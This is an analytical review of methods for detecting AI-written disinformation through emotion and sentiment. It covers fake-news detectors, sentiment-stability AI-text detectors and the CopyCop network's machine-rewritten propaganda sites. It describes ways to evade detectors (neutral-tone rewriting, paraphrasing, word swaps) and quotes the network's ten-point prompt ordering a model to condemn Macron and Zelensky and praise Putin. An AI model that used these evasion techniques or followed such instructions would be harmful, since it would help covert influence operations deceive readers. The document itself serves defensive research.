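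EmoDect was more accurate than competing detectors by 2.48% on one real-world dataset and 1.27% on another. These gains include the effect of the generated comments and the way EmoDect combines its four checks, so they do not measure how much accuracy it would lose without emotion features. The comments are a language model's predictions of how readers would feel, and even real readers agreed only moderately about emotion in the social media posts that Bagdon and colleagues studied.

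EmoDect is more relevant to AI-written operations than ExTax because it targets AI-generated material, but it still only classifies whether news is fake. A scammer and a state agency could post the same invented disaster, and consistent emotion between the picture and the comments would not show which of them was responsible.

### Labels as explanations

The best argument for emotion labels may be that they help people understand a detector's verdict. A moderator who sees only "disinformation, 0.93" can do little except accept or reject the score. If the detector also labels an appeal to fear and an attack on someone's reputation, the moderator can look for both in the post and overrule the detector if they are not there. Readers could use the same labels as a warning. The method needs only the text, so it can be applied to the first post of a new account or to a website with no followers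 to analyse.

*Lumen* (Shi, Silva and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to provide such labels without a verdict. Its 3,059 texts included 492 Facebook advertisements by the Internet Research Agency, along with phishing emails, fake news, and partisan and mainstream articles. Student coders marked persuasion techniques, indignation, blame and emphasis, while software measured how positive or negative each text was. Lumen predicted the coders' labels with a micro-F1 of 69.2%, a score that pools all the decisions. A neural network scored about the same (69.5%) and did better when every label counted equally (64.2% against 58.3%). Shi and colleagues still preferred Lumen because it shows which features matter most to its predictions.

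Deceptive texts in Lumen's data differ in emotional tone. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, fake news averaged −0.16 and phishing emails averaged 0.64, the most positive of any group. A single emotion score that treated negative language as suspicious would miss the phishing emails.

ExTax's explanations also have weaknesses. The classifier learns only from the commercial models' yes and no votes, so the one-sentence reasons those models give cannot describe how it reached a verdict. For a new post, ExTax predicts 17 scores. In testing, these matched the commercial models' labels with an average F1 of only 0.45, so a moderator would often see labels that those models would not have given. Luo and colleagues have not tested the explanations with moderators or fact-checkers, and they recommend using ExTax only to support human decisions.

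The labels also describe rhetoric without identifying the false claim. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, ExTax labels an article mocking Donald Trump's New Year's tweet for anger, attacks on reputation and simplification. A sincere opinion column could get the same labels. Modzelewski and colleagues found at least one persuasion strategy in 92% of disinformation and 72% of credible texts, averaged over five language models. Finding a persuasion strategy therefore multiplies the odds of disinformation by only about 1.3.

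PCoT's average F1 was 0.39 on texts in which the language models found no persuasion, compared with 0.85 on the other texts. Some of that drop occurs because disinformation is rarer among plainly written texts, which lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well. But Modzelewski and colleagues also think the detector can miss a false statement when there is no manipulative language around it.

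### Rewriting the emotion

An operator can change an article's tone with one instruction to a language model. Tahmasebi and colleagues had a model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. In their first experiment, they made real news negative and fake news positive. The macro-F1 of a RoBERTa detector trained on PolitiFact articles fell from 81.3% to 59.8%. The macro-F1 of SheepDog, which its developers had trained to ignore writing style, fell from 89.9% to 78.4%.

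Fake articles were most likely to evade detection when rewritten in a neutral tone. Llama 3.1, a general language model with no special training for the task, correctly identified 22 fake PolitiFact articles in their original form. It accepted ten of them as real after the neutral rewrite, four after the positive one and two after the negative one. On celebrity news, it accepted 128 of 267 after the neutral rewrite. Rewriting real PolitiFact articles in a negative tone led Llama to label 13 of 45 as fake, a risk that an honest but angry writer would also face.

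A human expert compared 30 of the rewrites with their originals and found changed facts in up to three of ten for a given tone. Most of the changes were in negative versions with altered quotations. All ten neutral versions in the sample kept their facts.

Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, tested rewriting with specific emotions and found that the effect depended on the data. Angry rewriting lowered SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact articles by 4.6 points, and happy rewriting lowered it by 17.1. On celebrity news, none of the emotions lowered accuracy by much more than a point. They warn that detectors relying heavily on emotional cues may be easy to mislead.

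An operator could change more than the emotion in a text. *MANTIS* (2026) reports tests in which a language model altered a news item's writing style, its emotional intensity or the way it invited readers to share it. Of the celebrity news items that Llama 3.1 had first classified correctly, it misclassified 42 only after the emotional change, 41 only after the style change and 82 only after the change in the appeal to share.

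Tahmasebi and colleagues also built a defence, AdSent, which trains a language model on articles that another model has rewritten in a neutral tone, removing most of the emotion. AdSent scored 89.9% on the original PolitiFact test articles, matching SheepDog, a strong detector trained on the original articles. It scored 87.8% on neutral versions of the test articles and was much harder than SheepDog to fool by changing the tone. The two detectors use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on neutral text.

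## AI-text detectors that measure sentiment

Operators can easily change a text's tone, so the amount of emotion in it is weak evidence of who wrote it. Some newer detectors instead measure how much the emotional tone changes when a language model rewrites the text neutrally. The premise is that the tone changes considerably if a person wrote the original, but hardly at all if a model did.

### Rewriting a text and comparing its tone

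*Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SentiDetect, a detector that measures sentiment. *DSIPA* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group in Shanghai, developed it into the DSIPA detector. Neither detector needs labelled training texts or access to the model that may have written the text.

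A language model first rewrites the text several times, five by default in DSIPA, under instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion." A sentiment classifier then gives the original and each rewrite three probabilities that add up to 1: that the text is negative, neutral or positive. For each rewrite, the detector calculates

change = |ln(neg / neg′)| + |ln(neu / neu′)| + |ln(pos / pos′)|

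where the marked values belong to the rewrite and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. It averages the result over all the rewrites. If the average is below a threshold, the detector labels the text AI-written. (Some formulas in the 2025 paper omit the bars, which would let a rise in one probability cancel a fall in another. The algorithm in the 2026 paper includes them.)

The texts and numbers in this table are invented, with one rewrite each and a threshold of 1.

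| Invented text | Before (neg, neu, pos) | After (neg, neu, pos) | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner's furious review | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.95 | Human |
| A chatbot's review of the same meal | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.74, 0.10 | 0.28 | AI |
| A clerk's notice about bin collections | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | 0.47 | AI (wrong) |
| A chatbot's review, written to sound furious | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 3.06 | Human (wrong) |

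For the diner, ln(0.70 / 0.30) is 0.85, the neutral term is 1.10 and the positive term is 0, which gives 1.95. The last two rows show how the method could fail. It could mistake the clerk's notice for AI text because the notice has no emotion to lose, and it could mistake the furious chatbot review for human text because the review has plenty.

Li and colleagues would expect the last case to be rare, because they think a model's text keeps its tone when it is rewritten. They suggest that curated training data and tuning to avoid risk make models write in an even, mostly neutral way. But none of their five test collections consists of text that a model wrote to sound angry, which an operator might well ask for.

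A second version of both detectors follows the neutral rewrite with two opposite edits. The model might expand the paragraph and then shorten it, or change it to the third person and back. The detector then compares the sentiment of the final text with that of the original.

The 2026 paper also measures stability without any rewriting. Li and colleagues scored the sentiment of each sentence and averaged the size of the change from one sentence to the next:

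emotional shift rate = (|s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂| + … + |sₙ − sₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

The measure is the average absolute change in sentiment score from one sentence to the next. For example, scores of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 would give (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45. In samples of 100 human and 100 AI texts from each of five fields, the average was about 0.31 for human texts and 0.15 for AI texts. This is the most direct evidence that sentiment changes less from sentence to sentence in machine text, though the averages do not show how many individual writers would be misclassified.

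### Scores against other detectors

Both papers use human texts and machine-written counterparts from the same five fields: news articles by 50 journalists, solutions to 164 programming tasks, student essays, abstracts of research papers and Yelp reviews. The 2025 paper used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 and LLaMA 3.3 to generate the machine texts, and the 2026 paper added GPT-5.2. The table gives the 2025 paper's F1 scores for GPT-4 text. GPTZero is a commercial detector, RAIDAR uses the changes a language model makes when rewriting a text, and R-Detect compares a text statistically with collections of human and machine writing.

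| Detector | News | Code | Essays | Abstracts | Reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RAIDAR | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| R-Detect | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SentiDetect | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

SentiDetect scored highest in every field, but its scores for news and essays are still low. For comparison, a detector that labelled every text AI-written would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are AI-written and F1 is calculated for that half. News is also the field closest to what influence operations publish.

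The abstract of the 2025 paper reports improvements of over 16% on Gemini text and over 11% on GPT-4 text. These are relative gains, and the absolute lead on GPT-4 text over Binoculars, the next best detector, is under eight points. For Gemini, the paper gives an average of 0.717, but the five scores in the same table row average 0.690, which reduces the gain to about 12%.

On the same journalists' articles, the rival detectors score about 30 points higher in the 2026 paper than in the earlier one. GPTZero scores 0.81 and Binoculars 0.883, while the two versions of DSIPA score 0.885 and 0.892, a lead over Binoculars of less than one point. DSIPA's scores also vary between tests. On news by GPT-5.2, it scored 0.84 on texts of 128 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 0.89 on texts of 256. Yet in another test, with articles cut to 200 tokens, it scored 0.93. The tests may differ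 in details that the paper leaves out, but differences of that size make a one-point lead hard to interpret.

The detector took about 2.2 seconds per 512-token text in Li and colleagues' tests, so a million such texts would take roughly 25 days if processed one after another. That is slow for screening every post but acceptable for checking a shortlist.

### Paraphrased and short texts

An operator who expects a detector can alter the text after the model has written it. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues used software that swaps individual words to mislead classifiers. SentiDetect's average F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.42 and that of Binoculars from 0.65 to 0.24, leaving neither of much use. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased a growing share of each text, all the detectors performed worse, but SentiDetect still performed best with 30% of the content replaced.

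Translation lowered the detectors' scores less. When the 2026 paper translated news texts into Chinese and back into English, the better version of DSIPA fell from 0.89 to 0.84 and Binoculars fell from 0.88 to 0.80. DSIPA's lead grew from one point to almost four, which is an advantage against operations that work in several languages.

For comparison, Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, tested an ordinary trained detector on tweet-length texts before and after running them all through the paraphrasing tool QuillBot. Before paraphrasing, the detector caught 95% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of machine authorship by about 32. After paraphrasing, it caught 34% and wrongly flagged 12%, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 2.8. Nobody has reported the same test for sentiment-based detectors on posts of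 this length.

Short texts are harder to classify even when nobody has tampered with them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a model can closely imitate a person's emotional expression over a few sentences, and gives as an example two hard-to-distinguish posts about a sunny day, each two sentences long. SentiDetect still beat the other detectors on texts of about 20 words, but all of them did worse than on longer texts. The 2026 paper reports scores for GPT-5.2 at several lengths and also lists very short texts as a weakness.

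| Field | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.785 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Abstracts | 0.753 | 0.821 | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| Essays | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.917 |

Sixty-four tokens is about 50 words, close to Olejnik's 300-character target for each persona's reply. If the news score of 0.785 came from equal precision and recall on a balanced test, the detector would wrongly flag about one in five human texts, and a flag would raise the odds that a text was machine-written less than fourfold.

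Li and colleagues propose joining several short texts so that a stable pattern can emerge. An investigator could do this with an account's posts if one author wrote them all. But many accounts in influence operations mix original posts with copied ones, and an ordinary user may write some posts unaided and polish others with a chatbot.

### What the sentiment score may be measuring

SentiDetect had its biggest lead on programming code, which contains hardly any emotion. On code generated by LLaMA 3.3 it scored 0.96, its best result in the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper suggests that comments and variable names carry indirect signs of sentiment. It is at least as likely that the detector partly measures something other than sentiment.

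When a model polishes text that a model wrote, the sentiment score may stay the same because the model changes little of the wording. RAIDAR uses this tendency without measuring sentiment, and it scored lower than SentiDetect, so sentiment seems to add something. But SentiDetect also uses different prompts and a different scoring method, so the comparison does not isolate what sentiment contributes.

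The rewrite is also always machine-written, so the detector compares a human text with a machine text when the original came from a person, and two machine texts when it came from a model. If a sentiment classifier scores human and machine writing differently even when the emotion is the same, the score will change more in the first case. This would still help identify the author, but not for the reason the two papers give.

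### Emotion classifiers do not transfer between human and AI text

Alsadhan found that emotion classifiers respond differently to human and machine writing. The study used six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, LLaMA 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Arabic-centred Jais) to write English tweets expressing one of ten categories, including anger, fear, joy and sarcasm. Each model wrote 1,000 tweets per category. Alsadhan then trained one classifier on human texts, another on AI texts and a third on both, and tested each on both kinds.

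| Classifier trained on | F1 on human text | F1 on AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| AI text | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Each classifier worked well on the kind of text it was trained on and nearly failed on the other kind. Random guessing among ten equally common categories would score about 0.10. The classifier trained on human text recognised some combinations of emotion and model, such as disgust in text by GPT-4o (0.75), but its scores for anger and fear, the emotions that matter most in work on influence operations, were not high enough for Alsadhan to list for any model.

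If a classifier recognises emotion less well in AI-written text than in human text, comparisons of emotion levels that rely on it alone are unreliable. Suppose that 40% of ordinary users' posts and 40% of an operation's AI-written posts are angry. A classifier trained on human text might recognise 80% of the anger in the users' posts but only 20% in the operation's. It would then label 32% of the users' posts as angry and 8% of the operation's. An operation that replaced its staff with a language model could suddenly appear less angry, even if its posts were just as angry as before. This problem largely doesn't affect the studies of Russian, Iranian and Chinese tweets, because people wrote both the operations' posts and the posts they were compared with.

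The size of the failure probably depends on how Alsadhan set up the test. The prompt forbade the models to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, but the human writers had no such rule. Human irony and sarcasm each came from a separate collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the collection. The "correct" label for an AI tweet was the emotion the prompt requested, whether or not a reader would have seen that emotion in it. An operator could let a model use the word "furious", and a classifier might then recognise more of the anger in its posts.

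LIWC's emotional tone score, where lower numbers mean more negative language, shows the same mismatch. The human anger texts scored 1 and GPT-4o's scored 93. This may be because GPT-4o expressed anger through sarcasm, as in "Lovely, another two hours on hold", which a word list counts as cheerful. The mismatch did not occur for every model and emotion. Gemini's disgust texts scored 1.2, which is more negative than the human texts' 16.8.

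Training on both kinds of text is the most useful of the three approaches for comparing an operation with ordinary users. The resulting classifier scores 0.71 on human text and 0.73 on AI text, so it makes about as many mistakes on one as on the other. Alsadhan treats the result as a disappointment because training on both lowered the score on each. A researcher would still need labelled text from the model the operation used, or from one that writes like it.

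### Whether AI text is more or less emotional

Studies disagree on how the amount of emotion in AI-generated and human text compares, partly because the models were given different writing tasks. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found that early models' news articles were slightly more neutral than journalists', with more joy, less fear and disgust, and about as much anger.

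Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found the opposite for edited arguments. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Measured with the NRC word list, the revisions contained 37–54% more positive language and 24–38% more negative language than the drafts. When the students revised their own essays, most categories changed by less than 5%.

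Part of that increase may come from grammar. The models used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. The NRC list consists mainly of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a text that replaces "I think it" with a string of adjectives will match more entries even if no reader finds it more emotional. Text with more emotion words can also show less commitment to a position. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the share of essays that were neutral on the assigned question was 69% higher among people who wrote mostly with a chatbot than among those who wrote unaided.

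*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites 2024 work by Carrasco-Farre showing that models' persuasive arguments engage more deeply with moral language than people's do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey, cites a finding by Bai and others that AI arguments were more logical and factual than human ones. Both results come from older models.

The operator's instructions probably affect a text's emotional tone more than the model's defaults do. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people rated 32 sets of arguments that models had rewritten with devices such as vivid language or imagery. The raters found 30 of the sets more emotionally appealing than the originals, although they agreed only weakly with one another. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), a prompt that called for emotion also produced the strongest signs of rational argument, so a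 model can combine the two.

Giving models examples of real posts narrows the emotional gap further. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models had only a description of the user, their replies to posts on X differed from the real ones in some 15 to 20 categories of topic and feeling. With the best set-ups, most of which gave the model ten of the user's earlier replies and some related posts, only seven categories still differed, and only for three of the nine models. Toxicity scores were still among the better features for telling the models' replies from real ones on X and Reddit. Fine-tuning the models on real posts had mixed effects and made some models' replies easier to detect.

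### Consistency across an account's posts

Stability can also show up across one persona's posts. Olejnik found that AI personas kept to their assigned ideology with little variation over 180 discussion topics. For the median persona, the standard deviation of the ideology score was about 6% of its average. Olejnik suggests that defenders look for accounts whose stance and rhetoric stay unusually constant across contexts.

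The suggestion is plausible but untested, because the experiment had no human comparison group. An activist who has argued for the same cause for thirty years may be just as consistent. The experiment also measured political stance, not emotional tone, and one of the eight personas varied by 23%.

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared human writers with three language models. The people's writing fluctuated more from year to year on 70–80% of the features measured, which covered style, thinking and emotion. Showing the models earlier writing for context barely changed the result. A classifier that used only this variability was right 94% of the time, but it labelled 19% of the human writers as AI. Training on equal numbers of human and AI writers reduced this error. Sentence length and estimated personality traits were among the classifier's strongest clues, so emotion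 was only part of the signal. The method also needs years of writing, which a newly created account doesn't have.

### From machine authorship to a covert operation

Every method in this section estimates whether AI wrote a text, which limits how well it can identify an influence operation. Suppose a detector recognised AI text perfectly and an operation wrote everything with AI. A flag would then multiply the odds that an account belonged to the operation by 1 divided by the share of legitimate accounts that post AI text. If one in ten legitimate accounts did so, the odds would rise tenfold, and no improvement in the detector could raise them further.

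The share may already be higher than that in some settings. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited this and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names. If legitimate political accounts used AI at the same rate, the multiplier would be at most 4.8. If operation accounts made up 0.5% of the total, only about 2.3% of the accounts the perfect detector flagged would belong to the operation.

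Many of the accounts flagged by a detector would belong to campaigners doing nothing covert. A tenants' union may draft its appeals with a chatbot, and a candidate with a small staff may use one for every post. Some researchers use rewriting to infer which family of models produced a text, but the union and an influence operation could be using the same model. The detector would correctly identify both sets of posts as AI-generated, and an investigator would still have to find out who was running each account.

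## Emotion in the AI-written articles of the CopyCop network

CopyCop is a network of websites that pose as news outlets and publish articles rewritten by language models for a Russian influence operation. Investigators identified the operation without relying on the tone of its articles, and some articles still contain traces of the operators' instructions to the model. Researchers can therefore study how emotional the articles are and where the emotion came from.

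### Storm-1516 and its websites

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for the operation, which began in August 2023 or earlier. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied 77 of its campaigns up to March 2025. VIGINUM judged that the campaigns mainly aimed to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably so that Western countries would stop aiding Ukraine. According to the full report, published by the French defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), 35 of the campaigns targeted Ukraine and 42 targeted Western politicians, elections or Russian opposition figures in exile.

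A campaign usually starts with a fabricated video, in which a deepfake or an amateur actor may play a whistleblower. The operators post it from a throwaway account or pay someone with a large following to post it. In at least half of the campaigns, they have also placed an article about the video on a foreign news site, so that the story seems to come from Nigeria or Egypt, for example. Pro-Russian influencers and the CopyCop sites then repeat the story.

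By March 2025 VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to CopyCop, and most of their content was press coverage that AI tools had reworded. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future's Insikt Group, reports over 300 sites created in 2025, at least 141 of them posing as French outlets. Many sites post only rewritten news until the operators need them for a fabricated story. Of 35 American sites registered in January 2025, 29 had not yet published one.

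Most CopyCop articles are therefore background that makes a site look genuine. The most emotional part of a campaign is often its video, which a detector that analyses only articles would miss. But the background articles appear before the operators use a site, so a detector that recognised them could give early warning.

Insikt Group attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, and says he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and Russian military intelligence. Hackers published data from Dougan's devices in November 2026, and Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports that the data confirm the think tank financed his work. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital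 infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). The operation was still active in September 2026, when DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described its latest targets.

### CopyCop articles and the French press

Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles that 84 CopyCop sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. Hosts were shutting the sites down at the time, so the collection contains only articles that were still online. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources in the press group SIPA Ouest-France. CopyCop had impersonated the group's main newspaper, *Ouest-France*.

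| Average per article | CopyCop | French press |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The subjectivity and objectivity scores come from VAGO, a program that counts words from French and English lists. The objectivity score is the number of factual markers (mainly names, dates and figures) divided by the total number of factual and subjective markers. A score of 0.74 means nearly three factual markers for each subjective one, and a score of 0.55 means little more than one. CopyCop scored lower on objectivity in 19 of the 20 subjects that Icard and colleagues compared, all except the Epstein scandal.

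The subjectivity figures are harder to interpret. The paper's formula defines subjectivity as the share of a sentence's words that express a judgement of degree or quality. Such words cannot make up half of a newspaper article, so 0.48 and 0.54 must be on some other scale. They show which set of articles is more subjective, but not by how much. CopyCop articles were also vaguer, but none of these scores measures emotion.

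### Four measures of sentiment

To measure sentiment, Icard and colleagues divided each article into ten parts, from introduction to conclusion, and had three models score every part. TabularisAI, a sentiment classifier, gives a probability for each of five levels from very negative to very positive. mDeBERTa-v3 chooses which of five statements, such as "This text is Negative", best fits the part. Qwen3.6, a general language model, rates the part from 1 to 5.

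The fourth method uses FEEL, a French emotion word list, and scores whole articles:

x = (negative words − positive words) / number of sentences

negativeness = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An article with equal numbers of positive and negative words scores 0.5. A hypothetical 14-sentence article with ten negative words and three positive ones has x = 0.5 and scores 0.62.

All four methods rated the CopyCop articles as more negative than the press articles. TabularisAI and Qwen3.6 also rated them as less neutral, while mDeBERTa-v3's ratings showed no reliable difference in neutrality. In TabularisAI's scores, negativity rose towards the end of CopyCop articles but stayed lower and steadier in press articles. Icard and colleagues give the example of an article about thefts of expensive bicycles, which blames Emmanuel Macron's government for ignoring the problem and so worsening an "already critical economic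 situation".

Each method has a weakness that could exaggerate the difference. The prompt for Qwen3.6 listed fear-mongering, loaded language and bias as things to consider, so its scores partly measure propaganda techniques. FEEL's score depends on the number of emotion words per sentence, so longer sentences can raise it even if the wording is no more negative. A tenth of an average CopyCop article is only about 25 tokens, or one or two sentences. Averaging over thousands of articles removes the random errors from scoring such short passages, but not a classifier's tendency to misread machine text, which Alsadhan found to be severe for emotion. TabularisAI was trained on synthetic examples, so it may detect negativity more easily in machine text than in journalists' prose.

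The four methods are unlikely to share all of these weaknesses, so the CopyCop articles probably are more negative. It is unclear how much this would help a detector. Icard and colleagues report the difference in charts and significance tests, and with about 5,000 articles even a small difference is statistically significant. Calculating a multiplier would require knowing what share of articles in each set exceeds a given level of negativity.

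### Leftover text and repeated sentences

The clearest evidence of machine authorship is text that the operators forgot to delete. Icard and colleagues used a language model to search the articles for such text and found it on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles, most of them on one site, the model that wrote the article had adopted a persona, often an expert with over 30 years' experience. Another 42 contained stray English. The remaining 115 contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron.

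These 238 articles are 9% of the collection, but the number is approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgements. Some of the English may also have another source. One example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is the standard text of a subscription box in WordPress, which CopyCop sites commonly use.

Even so, leftover text could be a much stronger signal than tone. If one legitimate article in 1,000 contained some, finding it would multiply the odds that an article came from CopyCop by about 90. If 0.5% of all articles came from the network, about 31% of those flagged would then be CopyCop's. The detector would miss the other 91% of the network's articles, although it could find most of the sites. It also depends on the operators making mistakes. Insikt Group suggests that these are frequent because CopyCop runs "uncensored" models, whose developers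 removed the tendency to refuse requests, which can make a model worse at following instructions.

Nearly 10% of CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. Icard and colleagues count this as further evidence of AI generation, but a person can also paste the same paragraph into two articles, and a model that rewrites a source twice will usually word it differently each time. The overlap is better evidence that the articles come from the same operator, particularly when they appear on sites presented as unrelated.

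### Which model wrote the articles

Insikt Group concluded that CopyCop probably used uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Its evidence was circumstantial. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a public event in Moscow, and one article listed the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which is close to Llama 3's. Insikt Group named two popular uncensored versions as likely candidates.

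Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, the detector that relies on models changing AI-written text less than human text. The similarity between the original and the rewrite is

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed / length of the longer text)

If a Llama model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should alter them less than they alter the press articles. Seven models each rewrote every article seven times, with prompts such as "Polish this text in French." A 1,500-character article that needs 450 edits scores 0.70.

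| Rewriting model | Suspected by Insikt Group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and two uncensored Llama 3 versions | Yes | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Mistral, and Zephyr, which is based on it | No | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Qwen2 | No | No reliable difference |
| Gemma 2 | No | Changed CopyCop articles more |

The three Llama models behaved as predicted, but Mistral showed the largest difference. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators used Llama models and may also have used Mistral ones. However, Llama and Mistral models may respond alike to any AI-written text, or to some other difference between the two collections. For example, press articles contain more quotations, and a model may treat quotations differently from the text around them. The test therefore does not identify the model. It also could not classify single articles, because the collection an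 article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in similarity between articles.

### The ten-point checklist

One CopyCop article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, begins with a checklist in which the model noted how it had followed ten instructions:

1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its essence and characters.
4. Do not mention other media.
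5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on French economic problems, if the original mentions them.
9. Talk about Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Do not write about people whom the original does not mention.

The checklist is the best evidence of what the operators wanted, because it records their instructions to the model. Three of the instructions require condemnation and one requires praise, but none requires anger or fear, and a writer can condemn a president without using emotional language.

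The model also followed its instructions less closely than its notes indicated. As proof that it had condemned Macron, it cited the phrase "We firmly oppose", but the phrase refers to conspiracy theories, and the article does not mention Macron by name. The article criticizes Zelensky only mildly, with the remark that events sometimes seem to contradict the president's promises. Its praise of Putin's "clear-sighted" vision is more obvious. Some of the instructions also conflict, because a model cannot both condemn Zelensky and obey the tenth instruction when the article does not mention him.

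Icard and colleagues link the instructions to condemn with the articles' higher subjectivity, the instructions to focus on economics with their rising negativity, and the ban on mentioning other media with their lack of quotations. The last link is weak because an article can quote a minister without mentioning a media outlet. The researchers did not test whether the articles portray Putin positively.

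Sentiment towards particular people might be a more useful measure than an article's overall tone, because condemnation of Zelensky and praise for Putin in the same article can cancel out in an overall score. A site that blames Macron in a story about bicycles and praises Putin in a story about Epstein shows a recognisable pattern, though a sincere admirer of Putin could write the same way.

The full checklist appears in only one article. Notes in the 115 articles with comments suggest that the operators gave similar instructions elsewhere, but these make up about 4% of the collection. Icard and colleagues infer that one fixed set of instructions applied throughout, which is plausible for many of the articles but unproven for the rest.

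If the negativity came from an instruction, the operators could remove it with another. Notes left in other articles from the network already describe different tones. One note on DC Weekly, an early CopyCop site, described a "cynical tone" towards the US government and NATO. In June 2025 the site Silver City News published a story about an alleged Russian plan for devastating strikes on Ukrainian cities, and Insikt Group found a note at the end that described the tone as "objective and factual". The story could frighten readers without emotional wording, and Insikt Group thinks it was probably meant to increase war fatigue in the West.

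A neutral tone would probably do little to weaken the background articles, whose purpose is to make a site look like a normal news outlet. It might even help the operators avoid detection, as neutral rewrites did in the experiments by Tahmasebi and colleagues.

### What a fair comparison would need

The CopyCop and press articles differ in several ways at once, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. The CopyCop articles are propaganda written by models and come from 84 small sites, while the press articles are news written by journalists and come from 12 established sources. Any of these differences could account for some of the negativity.

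Earlier research suggests that some of the differences, weak sourcing and a preference for opinion, come from propaganda in general and are not specific to CopyCop's method of production. Icard and colleagues cite work by Faye and others on a separate set of propaganda articles that VIGINUM identified in 2023. Only 35% of those articles cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream ones, and 78% were opinion, compared with 55%.

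The right control group depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

| Texts to compare with CopyCop articles | Main differences from CopyCop |
|---|---|
| Mainstream press | Author, purpose, type of outlet, openness about who runs it |
| The original articles that the model rewrote | Author and political slant |
| Human-written partisan sites that name their owners | Author, openness |
| Partisan sites that name their owners and use AI | Openness |
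| New rewrites of the same originals by the same model, without the orders to condemn | Instructions |

The last comparison would show how much negativity the instructions added. A researcher could run it with Llama 3, which is free to download, but would have to guess the exact model and the rest of the prompt. The comparisons with partisan sites matter most for detecting covert operations. A detector that separates CopyCop from *Ouest-France* may only have learned to recognise partisan writing. If so, it would also flag bloggers who openly attack Macron.

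Recorded Future (2024) reported in June that CopyCop took articles mostly from conservative American outlets such as Breitbart and the *New York Post*, from others such as Zero Hedge that critics had accused of spreading falsehoods, and from Russian state-owned or state-aligned media. Some of the negativity in a CopyCop article may therefore come from a partisan source article.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

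DC Weekly posed as a Washington news outlet and listed invented journalists. Its operators began using AI after the site was already running, so researchers could compare the site before and after the change. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Recorded Future (2024) reports that Clemson's researchers later connected it to new sites with names like those of defunct American newspapers.

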